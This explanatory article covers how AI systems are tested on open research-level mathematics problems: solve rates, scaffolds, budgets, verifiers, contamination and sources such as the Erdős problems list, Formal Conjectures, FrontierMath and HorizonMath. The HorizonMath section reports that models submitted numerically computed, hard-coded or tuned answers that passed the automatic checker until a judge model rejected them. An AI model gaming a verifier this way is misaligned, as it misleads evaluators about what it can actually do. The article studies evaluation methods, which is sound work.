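# Testing AI systems on open research-level mathematics problems: solve rates, scaffolds and test-time compute

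## What does it mean to test an AI system on open mathematics problems?

An open problem in mathematics is a question with no published answer. To test an AI system on open problems, researchers choose a list of them, give each one to the system under fixed conditions, and check its answers. The solve rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. Since late 2025, AI companies, academics and independent evaluators have run such tests, and people quote the solve rates as a measure of how well AI can do research mathematics. But a solve rate means little unless the reader knows which problems were on the list, what the "system" consisted of, and who or what checked the answers.

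### Open problems and exam questions

Whoever sets an exam or competition question knows the answer beforehand. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a set of lecture notes from Stanford, compares competition mathematics to chess because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of past problems to train on. None of this is true of research. A solution may not exist, or known methods may not reach it. A proof can run to hundreds of pages, and one early mistake invalidates everything that depends on it. It is often hard to tell whether a partial result is progress. A few statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. An AI system's failure on an open problem is therefore harder to interpret than a failure on an exam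 question.

Open problems vary widely in difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a test built from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In it, Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten these problems until Bloom collected them on his website, erdosproblems.com, and AI solved them with small changes to well-known techniques. Other problems on the site are famous in their fields and remain unsolved after decades of work.

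A solution can take several forms. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that someone believes but cannot prove, and solving one means proving or disproving it. The quickest disproof is usually a counterexample, since a single one is enough to refute a general claim. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Other problems require an explicit construction. The Open Problems part of *FrontierMath*, a family of tests from the non-profit research organisation Epoch AI, includes the task of finding a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a group called M23. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists, but nobody has produced one.

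### From a language model to an agent

A toy conjecture helps show what the parts of an AI system do. It says that, for every k, one can choose k different whole numbers from 1 to k(k − 1)/2 + 1 so that no two pairs have the same difference. For k = 3 the range is 1 to 4, and {1, 2, 4} works, with differences 1, 2 and 3. For k = 4 the range is 1 to 7, and {1, 2, 5, 7} works. Suppose nobody has checked any larger k.

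A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one ("unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able"). The model produces an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. It starts from a prompt, which here is the conjecture and an instruction to prove or disprove it.

Single-shot prompting means giving the model that prompt once and taking its first answer. On the toy conjecture, the model might work through k = 2, 3 and 4, see a pattern, and write a fluent argument for all k that has a gap in it, or it might find the right answer. Either way, nothing outside the model checks the answer before it reaches the grader. When Epoch AI released its first open problems in January 2026, it tried simple prompting of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think in their web apps. The models could generally solve warm-up versions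 with known solutions, but they showed little promise on the open problems and sometimes gave up after recognising that a problem was open.

An agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. In Liu's description, when the model's output contains a request to run a tool, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For the toy conjecture, the model could write a few lines of code to list all 462 ways of choosing five numbers from 1 to 11. None works, so the conjecture is false at k = 5.

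Knowing that, the agent can look for a reason. Five numbers make ten pairs, so each difference from 1 to 10 must occur exactly once. Getting 10 requires both 1 and 11. Getting 9 then requires 2 or 10, which are mirror images, so the agent can assume 2. Getting 8 requires 3, 9 or 10, but 3 and 10 would each repeat the difference 1, so the next number must be 9. The numbers 1, 2, 9 and 11 use up every difference except 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 18. The fifth number must lie between 2 and 9, since 10 would repeat the difference 1. But the distances from any number in that range to the other four add up to 17, so no fifth number works.

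The program around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It determines which tools the model has, what text it receives at each step, when it tries again, and whether anything checks its work. A scaffold for the toy conjecture might give each draft to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the reasoning behind it, and tell that copy to look for errors. The copy might well test k = 5 and reject the faulty general proof. In practice, the line between a bare model and an agent is less clear than these definitions suggest because, as Liu points out, companies ship their leading models inside general-purpose harnesses. Even a chat page may offer web search and code execution, so "we prompted it once" does not always mean the model worked without tools.

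All of this uses test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem rather than during training. Longer reasoning, more tool calls, more reviewers and repeated attempts all add to it. How much is useful depends on the problem. If the toy conjecture had first failed at k = 10, the same crude program would have had to check about four billion sets instead of 462, and a cleverer idea would have helped more than a faster computer.

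A budget cap limits the money, tokens or time a system may use on one problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a test with known answers, stops a model at 1,000,000 tokens and makes it submit whatever answer it has once it passes 660,000. For the Erdős problems, the cap is $300 and 72 hours per problem, so an agent that needs a fourth day to find a proof gets the same score as one that would never find it.

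### The solve rate and the choices behind it

The solve rate is a fraction:

solve rate = problems solved ÷ problems attempted

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. With a minimal set of tools, the models resolved 147 of them (30%) at $50 per attempt. Any such solve rate depends on the list of problems, the system, the budget, the number of attempts and the verifier.

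The list of problems probably matters most and is the easiest to overlook, because two lists of open problems can have little else in common. Adamczewski says that the sequence conjectures are of uncertain significance and that most have likely received little attention. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős so that a human solution to any one would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Solving 30% of the first list would be a very different achievement from solving 30% of the second.

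The budget can move the number a good deal too. The best model in Adamczewski's test scored 44% at $200 per attempt, but on a random subset of 100 of the conjectures. Anyone who sets 44% beside 30% is therefore comparing results that differ in both the budget and the list. (Since the subset is random, the change of list should matter less here than it usually would.)

An AI system includes more than the model. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI work with formal proofs, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn against treating solve rates from different systems as comparisons of models alone, because the available library of mathematics, the tools, the interface and the budget all affect the result. Human help, such as a mathematician nudging the model away from a dead end, is also part of the system, even if the write-up doesn't mention it.

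The solve rate also depends on the number of attempts. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds gives a higher figure than scoring one run, and researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that models had solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems at least once by October 2025, while the score at the end of that year was 40.7%. The verifier can also raise or lower the rate. A hasty reader may accept the faulty proof of the toy conjecture, while a strict formal checker will reject a correct idea that the model could not put into the required form.

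In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the Fields medallist Tao (2026) made much the same point by writing the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks for five things: the tools, the expense, the supervision, the tasks and the success rate. People who disagree about the claim have often filled in the blanks differently. Tao also complained that most of the public evidence comes from announcements, where "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom call such results a numerator without a denominator. Ten solved problems are much more impressive out of twelve attempted than out of ten thousand, although each of the ten solutions may be a fine piece of mathematics either way.

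### Three ways to check an answer that is not in the back of the book

An open problem has no answer key, so testers need another kind of verifier, meaning a program, model or person that decides whether to accept a candidate solution.

If the solution is a concrete object, an ordinary program can test it. In the toy problem with k = 5, widening the range from 1–11 to 1–12 allows the solution {1, 2, 5, 10, 12}. Finding this set takes a search, but a program can check it with ten subtractions. Researchers call this asymmetry a generator–verifier gap. The M23 polynomial has the same gap, since a computer can quickly check a proposed polynomial even though no known technique will find one. Most open problems can't be checked this way, because they call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test.

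Formal proof checking works for more kinds of problems. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs as code, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Proofs can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. In these tests, researchers supply the formal statement, and the model must prove either it or its negation. The kernel establishes that the proof fits that exact statement. As Jiang and colleagues stress, whether the statement matches what the mathematician had in mind is a separate question. Researchers call a mismatch a misformalization, and a small slip can cause one. In the toy problem, for example, starting the range at 0 instead of 1 makes the impossible case k = 5 possible.

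Mathematicians can also read the proof. The system writes an argument in ordinary prose, like the one about 17 and 18 above, and experts referee it as they would a journal submission. This works for any problem a mathematician can understand, including those nobody knows how to state in Lean. Referees can also judge whether an argument is new and readable, and whether it credits earlier work. But they can disagree or miss an error, and every new system takes more of the referees' time.

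### Why testers moved to open problems

For years the standard test of mathematical ability was a set of hard questions with known answers, and the FrontierMath benchmark was meant to be about as hard as such a set could get. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark in November 2024, with hundreds of unpublished problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, and a script compares each submission with the known solution. None of the six leading models tested, all of which could run code, solved more than 2% of the problems.

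According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that it was 94% by September 2026; Todd had forecast 32% for the end of that year. On Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, which Epoch AI describes as research-level mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98%.

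Part of that climb comes from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. When an answer key is wrong, a model loses the point for a right answer, so the older scores probably understate what models could do at the time. The errors affect how steep the climb looks more than the final scores. With the best models scoring 94% or 98%, the test is no longer useful for distinguishing between them.

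Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argued that benchmarks could no longer use questions that are all at once short, text-only, easy to grade and answerable by human experts. Test builders would have to give up at least one of these properties. Tests built on open problems drop the requirement that human experts can already answer the questions.

A second reason to move to open problems was contamination, which occurs when a problem's solution, or most of it, is in a model's training data or in the sources the model can search. The model can then score well by recalling an answer it could not have worked out. Any test with known answers carries this risk, because someone has to hold the answers. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, but OpenAI funded the work and had access to most of the solutions it had commissioned. This access is not evidence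 that anyone trained on the solutions, but outsiders cannot tell from a score whether anyone did.

An open problem has no complete solution for a system to recall, but earlier papers may still contain most of the needed argument. Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a spectrum, from copying a finished proof to combining known results in ways that mathematicians would accept as research. Open problems also leave room to measure progress when systems score near the maximum on other tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, but a pre-release version resolved 2 of the 68 Erdős conjectures (3%). The two tests differ in more than difficulty, because the Erdős test also requires a full proof in Lean.

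Once someone solves an open problem, the published solution can enter the training data of later models. All 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) were open in August 2026, but Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. Its remedy is to drop, when comparing future models, any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves a shorter list each time.

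## Where do the lists of problems come from?

The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős come from erdosproblems.com, a list that several other tests also draw on. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started the site in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it had 1,217 problems at the start of September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved.

### What Bloom's site holds

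Bloom aims to list every interesting problem from Erdős's more than 1,500 papers, and he admits that "interesting" is a subjective standard. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on one of his published problem lists or offered money for a solution. Otherwise, it usually has to make sense outside the technical paper it came from. Some of the problems are by other people, and Erdős only repeated them. Bloom has also reworded statements that he found hard to follow, and he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the meaning.

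In Problem 872 on Erdős Problems, two players take turns choosing whole numbers from 2 to n, and no chosen number may divide another. The question is how long one player can make the game last when the other wants it to be short. Below the question, Bloom notes what mathematicians have proved about a similar game with graphs. He adds that Erdős did not specify who moves first, which could change the answer. The entry also shows whether anyone has written the question in Lean, and visitors can leave comments or mark that they are working on the problem.

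Each entry has a status label, such as "open", "proved", "disproved" or "solved". "Solved" is for questions whose answer is something other than yes or no, such as the size of the largest set with some property. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, asked other Lean users which labels should count as open. Bloom replied that the labels come from a shared database that other people can edit, while he himself decides whether an entry appears in red (open) or green (solved). For many problems, he wrote, when they count as solved is partly a matter of taste. Someone may have proved a claim for all large numbers, so that only a finite computation remains, but that computation may be far too long for any computer.

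The count of open problems therefore depends on which labels are included. On 2 February 2026, Huschenbeth counted 685 problems labelled "open", "verifiable" (a single example could prove it) or "falsifiable" (a single counterexample could disprove it). Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 645 in the same database on 17 October, but he also included eight problems that a finite computation would settle and twelve whose labels concern what the standard axioms can prove. Huschenbeth's rule would give 625 for October, of which 593 were labelled simply "open".

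The list also grows while people solve problems on it. In January 2026 it had 1,179 problems, of which 483 were solved. In October it had 1,221, of which 576 were solved. So the number of solved problems rose by 93, while the number of unsolved ones fell by only 51.

### Why "open" is provisional

Every open entry has a disclaimer that the status reflects the site owner's current belief and that there may be literature he does not know about. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier work saying that, in practice, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site still listed as open.

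Two months later Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or working with it, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. They found that it had addressed 13 correctly and in the intended sense. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature. One of the eight, problem 1089, was answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled a question of Erdős. Feng and colleagues concluded that the 13 had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty".

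Eight out of 700 is only about 1% of the list, but eight out of 13 is most of the successes. Out-of-date entries can be rare on a list and still make up much of what an AI system "solves", because a problem with an answer in print is likely to be among the easier ones. (The true share of such entries is probably above 1%, since Feng and colleagues could find only the ones that Aletheia led them to.)

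In his paper with Adamczewski, Bloom criticises the use of his full list as a benchmark because the problems vary hugely in difficulty, in importance, and in how much effort people had already put into them. A system that settled 50 forgotten questions would score nearly 8% on a list of 652, while one that settled only the most famous question would score 0.15%. Adamczewski and Bloom single out AI's solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 as answers to famous questions on which mathematicians had written numerous papers. But by Bloom's rough estimate, by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five problems of the calibre he chose for FrontierMath Erdős.

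### Formal Conjectures: one problem, several statements

To use a proof checker, testers need the problems in Lean, and many take the statements from Formal Conjectures, an open repository that Google DeepMind released in May 2025. Anyone can contribute to it. The paper *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the repository has 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open research conjectures and 2,923 are research results that mathematicians have proved on paper. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly small checks that a definition behaves as it should. Bloom's site is the largest source, with 3,424 statements, followed by the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences with 1,800. Number theory and combinatorics dominate, partly because Mathlib does not yet have the definitions needed to state conjectures in some other fields.

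The early contributors wrote their statements by hand. Most newer contributors use AI tools, but a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must still approve each statement. Google DeepMind also runs its theorem prover AlphaProof on the submissions. If AlphaProof quickly proves or refutes a conjecture that has been open for decades, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the statement. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far.

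One problem often becomes several Lean statements. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and the Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every size 4k. A contributor might state the general conjecture, the known cases up to k = 166, and the first unknown case, k = 167. Finding a matrix for k = 167 would resolve one open statement but leave the general conjecture open. The repository has 827 open statements from Bloom's site, well above the number of open problems on the site, even though some of those problems have no Lean statement yet.

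The number of statements resolved can therefore differ from the number of problems solved. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 Erdős statements that were in the repository at the time and resolved nine. *Formal Conjectures* describes these as nine Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. It had settled two of the three parts of one other problem, and only a variant of another.

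Contributors keep adding and correcting statements, so the repository also has frozen subsets of 100 statements for comparing models. Its maintainers drew the first open subset at random from the open statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus all scored 0% on it with modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Thirteen now have formal proofs, one followed from a related conjecture that was newly resolved, and three turned out to have been settled already in the literature.

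Scores on the frozen subset of non-open statements are much higher. Models that answered once without tools proved between 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 39% (Claude Opus 5), and Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools proved 68%. These figures are weak evidence of research ability. Half of the 100 statements are textbook facts or checks on definitions, and the other half already have proofs on paper, so much of the work may be writing those proofs in Lean. An audit found that at least 14 of the 100 statements did not match their sources, including four that nobody could prove as written.

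One advantage of a public repository is that the statement exists before the solution does, so nobody can have worded it to suit the proof. After the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was announced, a formal proof using the repository's existing statement confirmed it. OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time also used the repository's statement, changing only notation and packaging.

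### Bigger collections

Some lists combine earlier ones. In January 2026 Przemek Chojecki released UnsolvedMath, a dataset of 1,146 problems. Of these, 632 come from Bloom's site and the rest from older collections, such as David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900 and the Millennium Prize Problems. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 ("tractable") to 5, and 662 are at level 1, so a system could score 58% by solving only those.

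Automated collection can produce much longer lists. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) used AI agents to read 1,233 papers, web pages and workshop problem sheets and extract 20,835 problems. A later step removed near duplicates. At this scale nobody can check by hand whether each problem is still open.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compiles 12,151 records from 62 collections, 93% of them in mathematics. It labels 51% of the records "open", which means only that the source described the problem as open on a certain date. Another 46% are "unassessed", often because the problem comes from an old workshop list that does not give its current status. The corpus also keeps duplicates, so a well-known conjecture may appear several times. A solve rate over the whole corpus would be close to meaningless, and Yao and colleagues do not report one. They test models on a much smaller set, built separately.

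### Pairing open problems with newly solved ones

That smaller set has 200 problems, each with a Lean statement. Ninety are still open. The other 110, called Rediscovery-110, were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, some by people and some by AI.

A model's failures are easier to interpret on the solved problems than on the open ones. For 85 of the 110 solved problems, Yao and colleagues either compiled a full Lean proof themselves or recomputed a finite object, such as a counterexample, so a model that fails on one of these has failed on a problem known to be solvable.

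The drawback is that the solutions are now public. An AI system produced the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems, and a later model from the same company may in effect have been trained on the answers. Yao and colleagues therefore report a second score for each model, which excludes problems that the company's own systems solved or that have a solution dated before the model's training cutoff.

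Seven models attempted 40 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones, with three hours per attempt. Without outside sources, the models solved between 0 and 3 of the 40 when they could end their own sessions, and between 0 and 7 when the harness kept resuming the session. The best result, 7 of 40 by GPT-6.1 Sol, becomes 4 of 15 after the exclusions. Letting models search material from before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions was public, made no consistent difference. With the live web, the best model solved 27 of 40, but that mostly measures search, since 167 of the 181 live-web solutions across all runs came from attempts that had fetched a page with a published solution.

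None of the models solved any of the ten open problems without a published solution to work from. That result alone is uninformative, because all ten might be hopeless. But under the same conditions, the same models also failed on at least 33 of 40 problems that do have solutions. Most of their successes without the live web were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. Much of the failure on open problems therefore probably comes from the models and the three-hour limit, and not only from the problems being impossibly hard.

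Even a list of 200 problems needed repeated checking. When Yao and colleagues reviewed an earlier version with 90 problems, they found that six had the wrong status. They removed a group theory question because its answer was already in the literature, and another because the claimed solution was wrong. They moved the other four, including whether ζ(5) is irrational, from the open group to the solved group because solutions had appeared during 2026. A later review rejected five new candidates, mostly because they overlapped with problems already on the list. AI agents did much of this checking, so a few similar errors may well remain.

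### Four ways to choose

The most direct way to choose problems is to ask an expert which ones matter. Lists made this way are hard, because important problems that remain open have usually defeated many people. Most of Bloom's 68 problems have had a great deal of attention over the past few decades. He tried to keep them independent, so that solving one would not immediately solve another. But seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers with no repeated differences, like those in the toy conjecture. A single new insight might settle all seven, although Bloom would find that very surprising. A solution to any problem on an expert's list is worth having, but the list reflects the expert's taste, and a fairly good system could score 0% on it, the same as a useless one.

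Choosing problems for tractability has nearly the opposite effect. dlscience (2026) introduced OpenConjecture, a collection that began with 890 conjectures from papers posted in February and March 2026, and used a language model to estimate how tractable each one was. Keeping only the conjectures with high estimates should give an easier list and a higher solve rate. The conjectures were at most a few weeks old, so few people besides their authors can have spent long on them. They may not all be independent, because one paper can pose several related conjectures. The selection is also somewhat circular, since a language model's estimates of tractability could favour the kinds of problem that language models do well on.

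Drawing problems at random avoids anyone's judgement about individual problems, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws recent conjectures this way. The sample still reflects the difficulty and history of the list it comes from. For example, the conjectures in Adamczewski's test on integer sequences had mostly received little earlier effort. A score on a random sample can also be used to estimate the solve rate on the whole list. The best model solved 44% of the random subset of 100, and from this the standard sampling formula puts its rate on all 492 between 35% and 53%. Nobody can make that calculation for Bloom's 68 problems, because he chose them for being unusual. The formula assumes that the result on one problem doesn't affect the chance of solving another. Related problems make the estimate less precise, as a smaller sample would, but this is probably a minor issue for the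 random open subset of Formal Conjectures, whose 100 statements come from 88 different source files.

The remaining option is to use problems that someone has solved but not published. In First Proof, mathematicians contributed questions from their own research for which they had short, unpublished proofs. Every question therefore has an answer, and the contributors know roughly how hard it was to find. The questions come from a variety of fields, which should keep them fairly independent. But each of the first two rounds had only ten questions, so each question changes the score by ten percentage points. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that such problems may be too easy for current systems. And since a person has already solved each one, even a perfect score would not show that a system can solve a problem that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

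## How can a program check an answer that nobody knows?

Two lists of problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath, are based on the generator–verifier gap. Each problem asks for something that is hard to find but that a program can check.

### A problem about overlapping committees

Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, contributed a problem from his 2019 paper with Paul Larson to Epoch AI's list. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, together with some groups of those points, called hyperedges. One can think of the vertices as people and the hyperedges as committees. Everyone must sit on at least one committee, and for any selection of committees, at most n people may sit on exactly one of those selected. Brian and Larson asked how many people such an arrangement can include, and they called the maximum H(n).

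Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, written by Brian, gives an example with eight people and four committees: {1, 3, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 8}. The first committee alone gives a count of 4. The first and third together also give 4 (people 1, 3, 6 and 7), because people 4 and 5 sit on both and aren't counted. There are 15 ways to pick one or more of the committees, and none gives a count above 4. So H(4) is at least 8, and Brian and Larson's upper bound shows it is exactly 8.

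For n = 20, the best known construction included 64 people, and the upper bound was 71. One version of the problem asks for 66 people and at most 20 committees. Brian chose 66 because a lower target might have been too easy and a higher one might have been impossible. A program can easily check an answer by trying all 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to pick from 20 committees.

Finding an answer is much harder than checking one. Brian estimated that in a smaller case, with n = 15 and 45 people, about 10¹⁶³ arrangements would remain even after some optimistic shortcuts. A computer testing 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 10¹³⁸ years. Even at n = 7, an undergraduate's program had to run overnight to establish that 17 people is the maximum, but a person can check the 17-person arrangement by hand.

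The full version of the problem asks for more than one arrangement. Brian and Larson had proved roughly that

½ n log₂ n − ½ n < H(n) < n ln n + 0.58 n.

For large n, the lower bound is about 72% of the upper one. The task is to write an algorithm that takes any n and outputs an arrangement beating the known lower bound by a constant factor, starting no later than n = 15. No program can test every n, so for problems of this kind Epoch AI runs the submitted algorithm on challenge values too large for a brute-force search. Success on those values is strong evidence of a general solution, but not proof.

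### The first solution

GPT-5.2 Pro failed every version of the hypergraph problem, including a warm-up that asked for the known case of 64 people. In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution to the full problem from GPT-5.4 Pro, as Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports, and Geby Jaff got one shortly afterwards. Brian confirmed the first solution. He had wondered whether the approach might be possible, but "it seemed hard to work out". The code repository *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* now contains a formal proof of the new lower bound. Together with Brian and Larson's upper bound, it gives a sharp formula for how H(n) grows, which testing individual values could not have done.

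Epoch AI then ran other models on the problem in its own scaffold, with four attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Three somewhat older models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, never did. That makes 5 successes in 12 attempts for the newer models and 0 in 12 for the older ones, which suggests a real change in ability over a few months, at least on this problem. (Epoch AI did not check whether the other successful models could also prove the general result.)

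### How Epoch AI builds its list

FrontierMath: Open Problems began with 14 problems in January 2026 and had 50 at the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, usually from their own research. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews them and places each in one of four tiers. When several tiers seem plausible, the board chooses the lowest. The definitions below come from Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and the examples were on the list at its launch.

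| Tier | What a problem needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | It is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | Build graphs that raise the lower bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | Solving it would be a good typical result for a strong specialist, though few people outside the subfield would pay much attention | Construct a family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points in characteristic 3 |
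| Major advance | The median person in a field as broad as number theory would take note | Find a polynomial of degree 23 with the symmetry group M23 |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any field would want to know the result | Find an algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing is enough to untie a knot |

Contributors to the first 14 problems also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have an even chance of solving each one. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, although many said their guesses might be no better than noise. Brian guessed one to three months for the hypergraph problem and thought that 5 to 10 people had seriously tried it.

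Each problem has its own verifier. Some verifiers do little more than substitute numbers into an equation, while others need specialised mathematical software. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions and has people and AI models review the code. It runs each new leading model four times on every problem, with Python, a command line, web search and a limit of one million output tokens per run. Once a verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician still has to confirm it before it counts in the headline total.

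Epoch AI publishes the Open Problems prompts but sells the verifiers, mostly to pay for the mathematicians' time. As of September 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. OpenAI had also funded the original FrontierMath, but Epoch AI owns the Open Problems list. Under the launch terms, a buyer must tell Epoch AI and the contributor about any success. Because these terms only concern successes, a buyer could report a solution without saying how many attempts it took.

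Epoch AI hopes the list will serve as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. The list shows what fraction of the problems anyone has solved, with any budget and any amount of human help. Epoch AI retires each problem once anyone solves it, so it gives no percentage scores for individual models.

The list also changes. On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed Brian and Larson's problem because, in hindsight, it fell short of the minimum bar for notability. The problem dates from 2019, so it cannot meet the ten-year requirement. In March Epoch AI had removed another problem, to which an AI had also produced a solution, because no solution would be publishable in its own right. Both decisions may well be correct, but a problem tends to look easier once someone has solved it. If solved problems are more likely than unsolved ones to be reviewed this way, the list will understate what AI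 has done.

### Four solved problems and the question of credit

By mid-September 2026, people and AI systems had solved at least four of the 50 problems. Some of these four solutions reveal much more about AI than others.

One problem asked for a genus 2 curve with a special point whose order is a prime of at least 31. The order is the number of times one must add the point to itself to get back to zero, and the largest known prime order was 29. In a test on 30 July, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a curve that passed the verifier. Epoch AI's *A Genus 2 Curve over the Rationals with a Rational Torsion Point* explains that the model had found the curve in a public database, where nobody had checked it for this property. Epoch AI counted the problem as solved and raised the target to 37. The answer is correct, but it is better evidence of skill at searching than of new mathematical ideas.

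The M23 polynomial was still missing at the launch, but in August Huang, Jackson and colleagues gave an explicit example in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*. They had used AI, but one of them said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions, so Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of size 668, which came from three people and Anthropic's model Claude. That size (k = 167) had been the smallest unknown case.

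The fourth problem asked for an elliptic curve of rank at least 30, when the record was 29. The rank measures how plentiful the curve's rational points are. According to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on 20 August and one of rank at least 31 appeared three days later. Both are credited to an internal Claude model working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell.

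Epoch AI originally counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and as solved by humans otherwise. On 16 September it added a "human + AI" label for cases in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and gave it to several problems, including the one on elliptic curves. It suggests treating these as AI solutions in a two-way count. The number of problems credited to AI could therefore rise without any new solutions, because collaborations that the old rule credited to humans can now be credited to AI.

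### HorizonMath: formulas, records and missing objects

HorizonMath has more problems and relies less on specialists to propose them. AI coding agents searched the literature for candidates, and human experts narrowed the list. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes 113 problems, up from 101 in an earlier version. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration, leaving 103 open problems. The verifiers are public.

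Most of the problems ask for a closed form, meaning an exact, finite formula built from standard constants and functions. One concerns an integral from physics whose value is about 1.77425. Its source gave no formula for this number, but GPT-5.4 Pro found one:

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. To check such an answer, a program evaluates the formula and compares it with a reference value computed directly from the integral. The two must agree to 20 digits, or to as many as the reference value has if that is fewer. This formula agrees to 140.

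The prompt gives at most five significant figures, so a formula fitted only to those would almost never match the remaining digits. But a model can write code that computes the integral numerically, which produces all the right digits without a formula. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, therefore reads each submission and rejects any that use numerical integration, truncated infinite series, hard-coded digits or coefficients that look tuned to fit. It rejected one answer for containing an unexplained correction of π/104.

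This judge has a large effect on the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 8 of the 113 problems (7%), but the judge rejected another 43 of its answers that had passed the numerical check. Without the judge, it would have scored 45%. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol Max had only 16 answers rejected this way, so without the judge it would have scored 26% and ranked below the older model instead of above it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may sometimes let a loophole through or reject a valid but unusual formula. Domain experts have checked all the accepted answers to open problems.

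Solving an optimization problem means finding an object that beats a published record. One such problem, which resembles the toy conjecture about differences, is to find seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row must start at 0 and increase, and no difference between two numbers in a row can occur again in that row or any other. The aim is to keep the largest number small. The record is 112, so the largest number in a solution must be 111 or less, and a program can check a solution by listing the differences. The remaining problems require an object that nobody has found, such as three mutually orthogonal 10-by-10 Latin squares. In a Latin square, every symbol appears once in each row and column, and two squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every pair of symbols exactly once.

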